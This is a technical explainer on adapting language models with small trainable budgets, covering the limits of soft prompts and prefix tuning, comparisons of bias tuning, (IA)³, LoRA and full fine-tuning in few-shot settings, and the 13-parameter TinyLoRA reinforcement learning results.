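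Current models can learn new label words from examples in the input, at least for simple tasks. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used in-context learning to detect illicit online promotion, with the original labels, inverted labels and abstract symbols. With two classes, the model came to rely more on how the examples paired texts with labels than on what the label words meant. With many classes, abstract labels worked poorly. The model had to learn an arbitrary link for every class, without meaningful names to help it tell similar classes apart.

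The output format can still matter a great deal when developers train a recent model. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports one run for each of three formats with Mistral-7B. On a dataset where every text has one label, the F1 score was 0.75 with letter codes, 0.79 with full class names and 0.85 with a JSON list. On patent data where a text can have several labels, the scores were 0.26, 0.28 and 0.84. A list has an obvious place for a second and third label, which probably explains most of that jump.

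## What can a prompt not make a frozen model do?

Unfamiliar label words and formats make a task harder for a soft prompt, but more examples or better preparation can often compensate. Some tasks may be impossible for a soft prompt however long it is trained. A prompt changes a frozen model's behaviour only through attention, which combines the prompt's vectors with those of the input, and the mathematics of a single attention head limits what this can achieve.

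### One attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. For the token it is processing, a head computes a query vector q. For every token j it can draw on, it computes a key k_j and a value v_j. The match between query and key determines each token's weight, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Leaving out a constant scaling factor:

a_j = exp(q·k_j) / Σ_r exp(q·k_r)

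t = Σ_j a_j v_j

Now place one trained vector before the input, and call its key k_s and its value v_s. The numerators for the input tokens stay the same, and the denominator gains one term. The trained vector receives the weight

λ = exp(q·k_s) / (exp(q·k_s) + Σ_r exp(q·k_r))

Every input token's weight shrinks from a_j to (1 − λ)a_j, and the output becomes

t′ = λv_s + (1 − λ)t

With the prompt added, the head's output is a weighted average of its old output and a fixed vector, v_s. The input can affect how much of v_s is mixed in, but not v_s itself. An input token that had three times the weight of another before the prompt was added still has three times its weight afterward.

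Suppose exp(q·k) is 3 for the first of two tokens and 1 for the second, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With values (4, 0) and (0, 4), the head outputs (3, 1). A new task requires the opposite weights, which would give (1, 3). A trained vector with exp(q·k_s) = 4 takes half the attention and leaves the tokens with 0.375 and 0.125, still three to one. If its value is (−1, 5), the output is nevertheless correct:

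0.5 × (−1, 5) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (1, 3)

But this works only for that input. Take another input with the same keys and the two values swapped. The head's original output is (1, 3), and the opposite weights would give (3, 1). The trained vector produces

0.5 × (−1, 5) + 0.5 × (1, 3) = (0, 4)

which is further from the target than the original output. Retraining the matrices that compute queries and keys could reverse the weights for both inputs.

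### Longer prefixes and more layers

With n trained vectors, the added part is a mixture of n fixed values in proportions that can vary with the input. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) points out that a prefix with as many vectors as the head's width can in principle shift the head's output in every direction. Trained prefixes seem to use little of this freedom. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 to classify emotions. In the first layer, the ten vectors' shares of attention hardly changed between inputs, so together they acted like a single vector, but in the third layer three of the shares varied widely.

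Longer prefixes also stop helping at some point. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, results improved as the prefix grew to 200 vectors for summarisation, but only to 10 for turning tables into text. Beyond those lengths, they fell slightly.

Additional layers loosen the limit more. The shifted outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, where they can change the attention pattern. Let α_i be the prefix's weight at position i in the first layer, μ its value, and H the frozen matrix that compares queries with keys in the second. Without a prefix, position i gives position j the score t_iᵀHt_j. Petrov and colleagues show that, if nothing else lies between the layers, the prefix changes this to

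(1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) t_iᵀHt_j + α_j(1 − α_i) t_iᵀHμ + α_i(1 − α_j) μᵀHt_j + α_iα_j μᵀHμ

The term with μᵀHt_j can make the second layer attend more to a certain kind of token. But only the first term directly compares the contents of the two tokens, and it uses the frozen H, which full fine-tuning could change.

Real models also have feed-forward layers between attention layers, and nobody has proved that a prompt cannot teach a deep pretrained model a particular language task. The paper's description of prefix tuning changed from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in the first version to "potentially less expressive" in the final one. The limit is even looser for soft prompts in T5's encoder or RoBERTa, where the prompt positions attend to the input, so the values they contribute are no longer fixed from the second layer on.

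Researchers also dispute whether the limit explains poor results in practice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, yet performed badly. It attributes this to a trade-off in which a prefix that is long relative to the input takes attention away from the input, while a short one has little effect. These findings are compatible with the equation for a single head, but they mean fixed attention ratios are at most part of the explanation.

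### What a prefix could teach small transformers

Petrov and colleagues tested their argument on small transformers that they trained from scratch, mostly on sequences of ten digits. The simplest had one layer and one attention head, and it learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a single-vector prefix achieved 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

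A second model, with four heads, learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to each digit, and adding 2 to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector was enough to make it perform any one of them. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer works on all four answers at once and that the prefix's constant shift makes the following layer favour one.

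| Model first trained on | New task | Accuracy with a prefix | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% | 85%, full fine-tuning |
| Four digit tasks | Any one of the four | 90–98% | – |
| Four digit tasks | Sorting upwards, then adding 1 | 93% | – |
| Four digit tasks | Replacing each digit by its number of occurrences | 0% | 92%, LoRA |
| English–German word pairs | English–Spanish word pairs | 0.2% | 94.8%, LoRA |

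In the last two rows, LoRA trained the same number of parameters as the prefix, or slightly fewer, so the size of the budget cannot explain the difference. On the word pairs, the prefix had 67,584 parameters and twice as many training steps as LoRA. When tested on its memory of the pairs used for training, it got about ten of 4,921 words right, all spelled the same in English and Spanish.

LoRA succeeded on the counting task even though it adapted only the feed-forward layers and left every query and key matrix frozen, presumably because it could change what later heads received in ways that depended on the input. This result complicates the explanation in terms of attention. The prefix may be weak as much because the shift it adds is constant as because it leaves the attention ratios fixed.

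Models of up to 32 layers, with prefixes of up to 100 vectors, still failed at counting. But with the longest prefix, the two deeper models reached about 50% on a related task, blanking out digits that occur too rarely, even though it was not a combination of the four original tasks either. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that being able to combine familiar skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can learn.

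### Models that a prompt can fully control

These limits apply to a model whose weights were fixed without prompting in mind. With suitable weights, a prompt can control a transformer completely. If the model must answer one input token with one output token, and the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^V possible rules for matching outputs to inputs. A prompt of one real token can select at most V of these rules, or ten out of ten billion when V = 10.

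Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single trained vector can specify any rule. The vector has V entries, which encode the correct answer for each possible input. The frozen weights only look up the right entry, so they need no new attention pattern. However, whoever writes the vector must already know the answer to every input. Longer answers require more vectors, and longer inputs require a deeper model.

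In a follow-up, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), the same researchers extended the result to continuous functions. According to a review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), one attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and the depth needed for functions on whole sequences grows in proportion to sequence length. The proof shows that suitable frozen weights exist, but it does not show that pretraining on text produces them.

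Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, do without special weights. They prove that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of fairly smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. Their prompt makes attention imitate kernel regression, which estimates a function at x from known values y_j at points x_j:

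f(x) ≈ Σ K(x, x_j) y_j / Σ K(x, x_j)

K increases as x gets closer to x_j. This has the same form as attention, with the prompt supplying the points and their values.

The prompt has to cover the range of possible inputs, which is difficult when they vary in many directions. A grid with ten points in each direction has ten points for a function of one variable and a million for a function of six. The inputs may actually vary in far fewer directions than the width of their vectors suggests. Hsu and Lai also find a trade-off between the prompt's length, the model's width and the size of the numbers in the prompt.

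Training may not find such a prompt even where one exists. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes for a GPT-2 with random weights, and they did barely better than always choosing the most common class. In any case, these constructions put the answers into the prompt, while few-shot learning depends on skills the frozen model already has.

### The prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, approach the question through probability. A model trained to predict sequences from many different tasks should come to behave like a Bayesian predictor. It starts with a probability for each task τ, updates these probabilities on the text x so far, and averages the tasks' predictions:

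p(next | x) = ∫ p(next | x, τ) p(τ | x) dτ

A prompt works as extra evidence that shifts p(τ | x) towards the desired task.

Their experiments use coin flips. If pretraining covers coins with every possible bias equally often, the ideal predicted probability that the next flip is heads, after h heads in n flips, is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A developer could prompt the model with one head and five tails to prepare it for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. This gives a prediction of 2/8 = 0.25, the closest to 0.2 that six flips can get. A prompt with 200 heads in 1,000 flips gives 0.2006.

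A long enough prompt can always specify the task in this way if the target is a single task to which pretraining gave some probability. Genewein and colleagues identify two situations in which it may be necessary to change the weights:

- The target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose each sequence comes from a coin with either 20% or 80% heads, and the model has to work out which. The ideal predictor considers only those two biases. But when a model starts with all biases equally likely, any series of flips leaves it with a single range of plausible biases around one peak, never two separate peaks.
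- The target requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task. A coin whose exact bias never came up does not count, because the model has seen similar ones. For large language models, whose pretraining data covers so much, it is hard to say what would count.

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes sequences step by step. Six soft prompt vectors were enough for ideal predictions on the single coin, but the best six real flips were not. No prompt gave ideal predictions on the two-coin mixture, and lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors did not help. Full fine-tuning succeeded on both networks, as did LoRA on the transformer, the only network they tried it on. They used 256,000 training sequences, so the prompts did not fail for lack of examples.

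The theory does not strictly cover soft prompts, which do not correspond to any real series of coin flips and can put the network into unusual internal states. With a soft prompt, even an untrained transformer came close to the ideal on the two-coin mixture, but its predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in training. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much more soft prompts can do than real tokens.

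### Memorising word pairs and combining relations

*Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of adapting T5-base, a pretrained language model: full fine-tuning and a soft prompt of 100 vectors. Its benchmark, TaskBench500, builds tasks from simple relations between words or names. Some relations are lexical, such as a word's antonym, some are factual, such as a person's occupation, and some pair words at random.

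The first test was to memorise 1,000 training pairs. Full fine-tuning memorised all three kinds of pairs perfectly, taking about 20,000 updates on the random pairs. Prompt tuning did not fully memorise any of the three, and on random pairs it needed more than 200,000 updates before it made any real progress.

The prompt has more than enough room for this information. Picking one of about 9,000 words takes 13 bits, so 1,000 random pairs take about 13,000 bits, while the prompt's 76,800 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold 1.2 million bits. The difficulty must therefore be in getting the frozen model to use the prompt as a word list, or in finding a prompt that makes it do so.

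The second test measured accuracy on new inputs, for both simple relations and combinations of them. Word-level combinations included chains such as "father's occupation". Sequence tasks applied a relation to every item in a list or filtered the list.

| Training data | Method | Simple relations | Word-level combinations | Sequence tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full fine-tuning | 46.9 | 39.5 | 21.5 |
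| Full | Prompt tuning | 42.6 | 28.1 | 11.5 |
| 32 examples | Full fine-tuning | 33.6 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| 32 examples | Prompt tuning | 32.4 | 21.7 | 6.9 |

With full training data, prompt tuning scored 4 points below full fine-tuning on simple relations and 10 to 11 points below it on the rest. Its inability to memorise arbitrary pairs therefore did little harm on simple relations, where the model could draw on its pretraining. With 32 examples, the two methods scored almost the same, because full fine-tuning's scores had fallen further. Li and colleagues suggest that so few examples may not convey the details of a complex task, in which case the greater flexibility of full fine-tuning would not help.

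Some sequence tasks were hard because the lists of names had no separators, so the model could not tell where one name ended and the next began. When Li and colleagues marked the boundaries in the tasks that apply a relation to every item, full fine-tuning's score rose from 13.4 to 67.4, but prompt tuning's rose only from 5.4 to 18.0. Unclear boundaries therefore explain little of prompt tuning's deficit on these tasks.

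### Three kinds of failure

A poor score can have any of three causes, and each needs a different remedy. There may be no values of the trained parameters that solve the task. Such values may exist, but training does not find them. Or the examples may fit several rules, and training settles on a wrong one.

If no prompt can solve the task, more examples and longer training won't help, and the developer has to train a different part of the model or a larger one. For the two-coin mixture, there is a proof that no prompt made of real flips works. Petrov and colleagues' zero scores are weaker evidence, because training can fail even when a good prefix exists.

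If training fails to find a solution, a better starting point or more updates can help. For example, pre-training Gu and colleagues' sentiment prompts solved the problem without more trainable parameters or more examples of the task.

Ordinary written prompts can also fail to bring out a skill the model has. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output corresponds to words describing the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. Successful prompts activated these heads more strongly than unsuccessful ones. Replacing the heads' output in failed prompts with an amplified average from successful ones corrected some of the answers.

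If the examples do not identify the task, the model does well on them and badly on new cases. The single example 2 → 4 fits adding 2, doubling and squaring. A larger trained part does not help and may hurt, because it can fit more of the wrong rules. The developer needs more examples, or earlier training that makes the right rule more likely.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove results on all three problems for prompts made of real words. For some sets of questions, no fixed transformer has a reasonably short prompt for every possible assignment of answers. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, though a search may still do well on ordinary tasks. The number of examples has to grow roughly in proportion to prompt length for performance on those examples to carry over to new cases.

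## When does a larger budget give better few-shot results?

If small budgets reduce overfitting by leaving less room to fit wrong rules, they should do best when examples are scarcest. In Gu and colleagues' 32-example tests, full fine-tuning instead beat soft prompts, but the two methods differ in more than the number of trained parameters. A fairer test would vary that number and as little else as possible.

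### Training only the biases

Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, came close to such a test. They adapted RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge, which have 330 and 223 million parameters by their count, to eight classification datasets with 16 training examples per class. They used another 16 per class to decide when to stop training, and chose the other settings by cross-validation on all 32. They trained either all the weights or only the biases, which are about 0.1% of the total. The table averages their scores over the eight datasets, and each dataset's score is a mean over ten samples of examples.

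| Trained part | How the model answers | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | new output layer | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| All weights | label words, written template | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Biases | label words, written template | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| All weights | label words, no template | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Biases | label words, no template | 72.5 | 65.4 |
| Nothing | in-context learning | 54.0 | 37.1 |

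With a written template, training a thousandth of the parameters instead of all of them barely changed the average score. On RoBERTa, bias-only tuning was among the best methods on six datasets and full fine-tuning on three, while on ALBERT the two tied. This suggests that overfitting hurt full fine-tuning little, if at all. Using label words instead of a new output layer made a much larger difference, adding 11 points on RoBERTa and 16 on ALBERT.

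The written templates came from earlier papers and may have been tuned on large validation sets. Logan and colleagues avoid this problem with null prompts, which contain only the input and the gap, so the developer chooses only the label words and the order of the parts. They recommend combining null prompts with bias-only tuning. This works well on RoBERTa, but on ALBERT the score is 9 points lower than with a written template.

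The RoBERTa experiments also covered other budgets. The smallest option used about ten parameters to rescale the label words' scores, the next used about a thousand to adjust the label words' vectors, and the largest used about ten million in adapters. Performance rose substantially as the budget grew to about 100,000 parameters, the number of biases, then levelled off or fell. The two smallest options act only at the output and cannot change what the model computes before it, so the options differ in more than budget.

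In the same experiments, prompt tuning with a frozen model and up to 20 soft prompt vectors (20,480 parameters) did worse on average than hand-written prompts. On some datasets it trailed fine-tuning by a wide margin, up to about 40 points on CB.

### What the small budget contributed to T-Few

The best-known few-shot result for a small budget comes from T-Few, a complete recipe by Liu and colleagues. It adapts T0, the instruction-tuned version of T5, by training only the (IA)³ scaling vectors. It first trains these vectors for 100,000 updates on T0's training tasks, so training on a new task starts from shared parameters. T-Few also adds two losses to the usual one.

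The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of the wrong answers. If the wrong answers contain N tokens in total, it is

L_UL = −(1/N) Σ log(1 − p(wrong token))

The second loss corrects for length. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. An answer of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total of 0.25 and loses to a one-token answer with 0.4. T-Few instead averages the log-probabilities over the T tokens of an answer y:

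β(y) = (1/T) Σ log p(y_t)

By this measure the two-token answer wins. The loss then rewards the model for ranking the correct answer first:

L_LN = −log(exp β(correct) / Σ exp β(y))

where the sum runs over all permitted answers. T-Few simply adds the three losses together, so there are no weights to tune.

With 20 to 70 examples per task, T-Few averaged 72.4 on eleven test sets that T0 had not trained on. GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, averaged 66.6 with in-context learning. On RAFT, T-Few scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for people and 62.7% for GPT-3. Training T-Few took about as much computation as 20 GPT-3 predictions with examples in the input.

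Much of this performance came from the base model. Liu and colleagues report an average of 66.9 for T0 before training on the new tasks, but the scores they list for the eleven test sets average 62.5, which is the figure comparable with the others. T0 was only 4 points behind GPT-3 without any examples from these tasks. The T5 model from which T0 was made averaged 49.6 with in-context learning. Training on the new tasks added about 10 points to T0's average, 3 of them from HellaSwag, a dataset in which the model picks the best continuation of a text.

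A test on the 3-billion-parameter T0 better isolates the effect of the budget. (IA)³ averaged 64.6 with 540,000 trained parameters, and full fine-tuning averaged 63.3. Both used the same two extra losses, and the (IA)³ vectors had no earlier training. Scores on individual datasets varied by several points between samples, so this is weak evidence that the small budget helped, but good evidence that it did no harm. The extra losses had a larger effect, raising the full fine-tuning average from 60.7 to 63.3.

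The ingredients also depend on each other, since the earlier training of the vectors helped only in combination with the extra losses. The 11-billion-parameter T-Few scored 72.4 with both, 70.8 with only the extra losses, 68.3 with only the earlier training, and 69.7 with neither.

### A case where full fine-tuning wins

In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning by Manipulating Hidden States of Pretrained Language Models*, Yang, Li and Lam (2022) found a clear advantage for the largest budget. They trained RoBERTa-large on 64 examples from each of three datasets. They use "P-tuning" to mean a soft prompt at the input, and P-tuning v2 adds trained vectors at every layer. Their own method leaves the model's computation unchanged and learns which layers, dimensions and tokens of its hidden states to use. With every method, they also trained a new output layer, which the parameter counts below exclude.

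| Method | Trained parameters | IMDB | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-tuning, 3 vectors | 3,072 | 75.3 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| P-tuning v2, 1 vector per layer | 25,600 | 81.8 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Selecting from hidden states | 2,073 | 86.8 | 69.7 | 69.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 355 million | 88.2 | 71.1 | 80.2 |

Yang and colleagues cut the prompts to one or three vectors to reduce overfitting, but full fine-tuning beat P-tuning by 13 points on IMDB film reviews and 12 on SciTail. On MRPC, both kinds of prompt did about as well as always giving the more common answer. With 45,000 IMDB reviews and 50 vectors, P-tuning reached 94.3%, practically the same as full fine-tuning (94.1%).

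The setup put soft prompts at a disadvantage. They were initialized randomly, and a new output layer replaced the label words that had helped so much in Logan and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues also don't report how much results varied between samples, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, their method trained fewer parameters than P-tuning and scored 11 points higher on IMDB. On SciTail, which requires comparing two sentences, it scored 11 points lower than full fine-tuning. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' label vectors showed the same split between sentiment and sentence-pair tasks.

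### Why equal counts are not equal capacity

Liu and colleagues compared many methods on the 3-billion-parameter T0, using the same few-shot datasets. The averages below come from runs with the length-normalised loss but not the unlikelihood loss. Compacter++ is a compressed adapter, and FISH Mask trains a selected 0.02% of the existing weights.

| Method | Trained parameters | Average accuracy |
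|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 10 vectors | 41,000 | 52.1 |
| Soft prompt, 100 vectors | 409,000 | 49.8 |
| (IA)³ | 540,000 | 64.1 |
| Compacter++ | 540,000 | 61.1 |
| FISH Mask | 600,000 | 57.7 |
| Biases and normalisation layers | 1.3 million | 56.7 |
| LoRA | 9.1 million | 62.6 |
| Adapters | 12.9 million | 60.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 billion | 63.3 |

Few-shot scores differ by up to 14 points among methods with 400,000 to 600,000 trainable parameters, partly because the methods place those parameters in different parts of the model. Scaling vectors act directly on the signals in every layer, while a soft prompt at the input affects them only through attention. Making the prompt ten times longer lowered its score.

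On T0, bias-only tuning scored 6.5 points below full fine-tuning, a much worse result than on RoBERTa. T0 inherits T5's design, which has few biases to train. Liu and colleagues also trained the biases at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, a tenth of the rate they used for LoRA and adapters, so some of the gap may come from too little training.

The starting values of the trainable parameters matter even when their number and position are the same. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, which adds the same kind of low-rank matrix but starts it from the strongest components of the original weights. After training Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 programming examples, PiSSA scored 40.5% on one coding test and LoRA scored 37.0%, but LoRA scored about a point higher on another. PiSSA also damaged the model's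 predictions of general text four times as much as LoRA did.

The learning rate has to change with the budget too. Each Adam update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate η, so it moves N parameters a total distance of about η√N. P-tuning's prompt of three vectors has 3,072 parameters and RoBERTa-large has 355 million, so the prompt needs a learning rate about 340 times higher to move as far per update. Yang and colleagues used 0.01 for the prompts and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 1,000.

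This estimate is rough because parameters in different places have different effects. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on customer tasks from the company Baseten. LoRA trained 3 to 13% of the parameters. For that share, the formula gives a learning rate three to six times higher than for full fine-tuning, but the best rate was about 33 times higher. The best LoRA rate was close to 0.001 at every model size, and tripling it made training unstable on several of the larger models.

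Comparing budgets at one shared learning rate can therefore favour either the smaller or the larger budget. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that propose small-budget methods. Only 25 clearly matched the training data, the adapted parts of the model and the budgets, and only seven documented a proper choice of learning rate for each method. When Li and colleagues tuned the rate separately for six methods on Qwen2.5-7B, all six scored between 82.6% and 83.9% on GSM8K at three budget sizes. These methods all modify weight matrices and were trained on 20,000 examples, so the scores might not be as close for soft prompts or few-shot learning.

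### When extra parameters do harm

Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, tested the overfitting argument by varying LoRA's rank. The main experiment trained DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, on 5,000 images, a fifth of which had wrong labels. Test loss was lowest at rank 1. It rose steeply between ranks 16 and 24, where the adapter became able to fit almost all the labels, including the wrong ones. The loss peaked at rank 64. With correct labels, it rose only slightly as the rank grew.

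A larger budget did the most harm when it allowed the model to memorise wrong labels. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples would not have predicted the budget at which this began. The output layer alone had 19,300 parameters for 5,000 images, but it could not fit the wrong labels without an adapter.

The advantage of a tiny budget depends on the model as well as the data. A rank-1 update beat training all the weights of the same matrices on three of four image models. On the fourth, and on Qwen2.5-7B, training all the weights gave a slightly lower loss, even with wrong labels in the data.

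### Examples, model size and budget together

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) come closest to varying all three on recent models. They adapted Gemma-2 models of three sizes to 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Besides in-context learning and fine-tuning, they tested a combination in which every training and test input begins with a few solved examples. To choose settings without a validation set, they had the model predict each example before training on it, and kept the settings with the best predictions. The table shows average accuracy. LoRA had rank 16, which means tens of millions of trainable parameters.

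| Method | 2B, 30 examples | 9B, 30 | 27B, 30 | 2B, 150 examples | 9B, 150 | 27B, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| LoRA | – | 59.1 | – | – | 70.2 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, examples in input | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |
| LoRA, examples in input | – | 67.6 | – | – | 78.9 | – |

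With 30 examples, in-context learning beat full fine-tuning at every model size, though its lead shrank from 10 points on the smallest model to 2 on the largest. With 150 examples, full fine-tuning led by 8 to 13 points, because in-context learning hardly improved with the extra data.

LoRA was 6 points ahead of full fine-tuning with 30 examples and level with it at 150, which fits the overfitting argument, but full fine-tuning may also have scored lower because its learning rate was too high. Bornschein and colleagues tried the same rates for both methods, from 0.0001 to 0.0003, with different optimisers. O'Neill and colleagues found the best rate for full fine-tuning near 0.00003, below that range. LoRA's lead disappeared when the input included solved examples. Adding those examples raised full fine-tuning by 16 points on the 9-billion-parameter model, far more than changing the budget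 did.

Whether training helps depends on what the model can already do. In one test, the model was given a 20-digit binary string and had to output, for each digit, whether the count of ones so far was even or odd. The largest Gemma-2 barely reached 2% with 300 examples in its input, while full fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples. But in translation from Kurdish or Bemba into English, fine-tuning did slightly worse than in-context learning. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model already had the skill and that training on a few sentences weakened it.

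When examples are plentiful, a larger budget gives reliably but only slightly better results. With 5,000 examples, O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had a validation loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Raising LoRA's rank improved results up to a rank of about 64, though rank 32 was almost as good.

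Larger models may need smaller budgets, as Morris and colleagues report for a fixed dataset. They also report that Qwen2.5 models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama 3 models for the same performance. However, both findings come from reinforcement learning on thousands of problems. A larger budget adds little when remixing adapters, where training only the routing weights came within 2 points of training the adapters as well.

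Controlled evidence is missing for the smallest budgets on current models. Bornschein and colleagues compared only two budgets on one model size, and the smaller budget was still tens of millions of parameters. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) varies LoRA's rank from 1 to 128 with 500 examples, but its models are DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and RoBERTa-base (125 million), and it uses the same learning rate for every rank. To find out when a larger budget improves few-shot results, researchers would have to train current models of several sizes on 8 to 128 examples, with budgets from a few hundred parameters to all the weights, and tune the learning rate separately for each budget.

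## Can a reasoning model be adapted with 13 parameters?

The smallest trainable budgets that have worked on models with billions of parameters come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Morris and colleagues used it to train only 13 parameters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%.

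The model went through GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems three times, making four attempts at each problem per pass. That makes about 90,000 checked answers, so this was not few-shot learning.

### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

LoRA cannot go this low because its two trainable factors have to match the height and width of the weight matrix. *LoRA-XS* (2024) avoids this by taking both factors from the frozen weights. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix W into directions ordered by strength, and LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest:

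W ≈ UΣVᵀ

V holds the input directions, U the output directions, and Σ their strengths. All three stay frozen. Training changes only a small matrix R with r rows and r columns:

W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

R recombines the strongest directions of W. It has r² entries however wide the model is, so rank 2 costs four numbers per matrix.

Even at rank 1, LoRA-XS needs one number for every matrix it adapts. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, or 196 in all, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 560. Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, removes this minimum by building R from u fixed random matrices:

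R = v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u

Only the coefficients v₁, …, v_u train, and several weight matrices can share the same ones. With n layers, m matrices per layer and n_tie matrices in each sharing group, the budget is

N = nmu / n_tie

If each group of 16 neighbouring matrices in Qwen2.5-7B shares one trainable parameter, the 196 matrices need 13 parameters (196/16, rounded up). Sharing one parameter across all 196 matrices reduces the total to one.

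With u = 1, that number multiplies a fixed random pattern, so training can change only the pattern's strength and sign. The effect still differs from matrix to matrix, because each has its own U, Σ and V.

Morris and colleagues tested several ways to use a given budget on 3-billion-parameter models. Rank 2 worked slightly better than rank 1, but higher ranks did worse, perhaps because they make the few coefficients harder to train. Reducing u to 1 before letting matrices share coefficients worked better than sharing first. When sharing was necessary, grouping matrices at a similar depth worked better than grouping matrices of the same type, such as all the query matrices. Storing each number in 32 bits worked better than storing it in 16, even when the total number of bytes was the same.

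### Rewards and demonstrations

Supervised training gives the model a written solution to each problem and raises the probability of every token in it. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives it only the problem. In the version used here, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several solutions, and a program assigns each a reward R of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The program then compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

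A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

If one of four solutions is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage A of 1.73, and the others get −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in solutions with a negative one. If all four solutions are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

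With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K and supervised training reached 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning added about 4 points, while supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each budget, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

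### The starting score depends on the test

Morris and colleagues also trained the model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the results for four of them and the average of all six.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
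| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 16.7 | 65.0 | 54.4 |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Here the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, so training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points instead of 15. The reported gain therefore depends heavily on the evaluation setup.

The harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Across all six, training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of full fine-tuning's gain, and training 196 achieved 87%. But the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so differences in testing may account for part of these gains too. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

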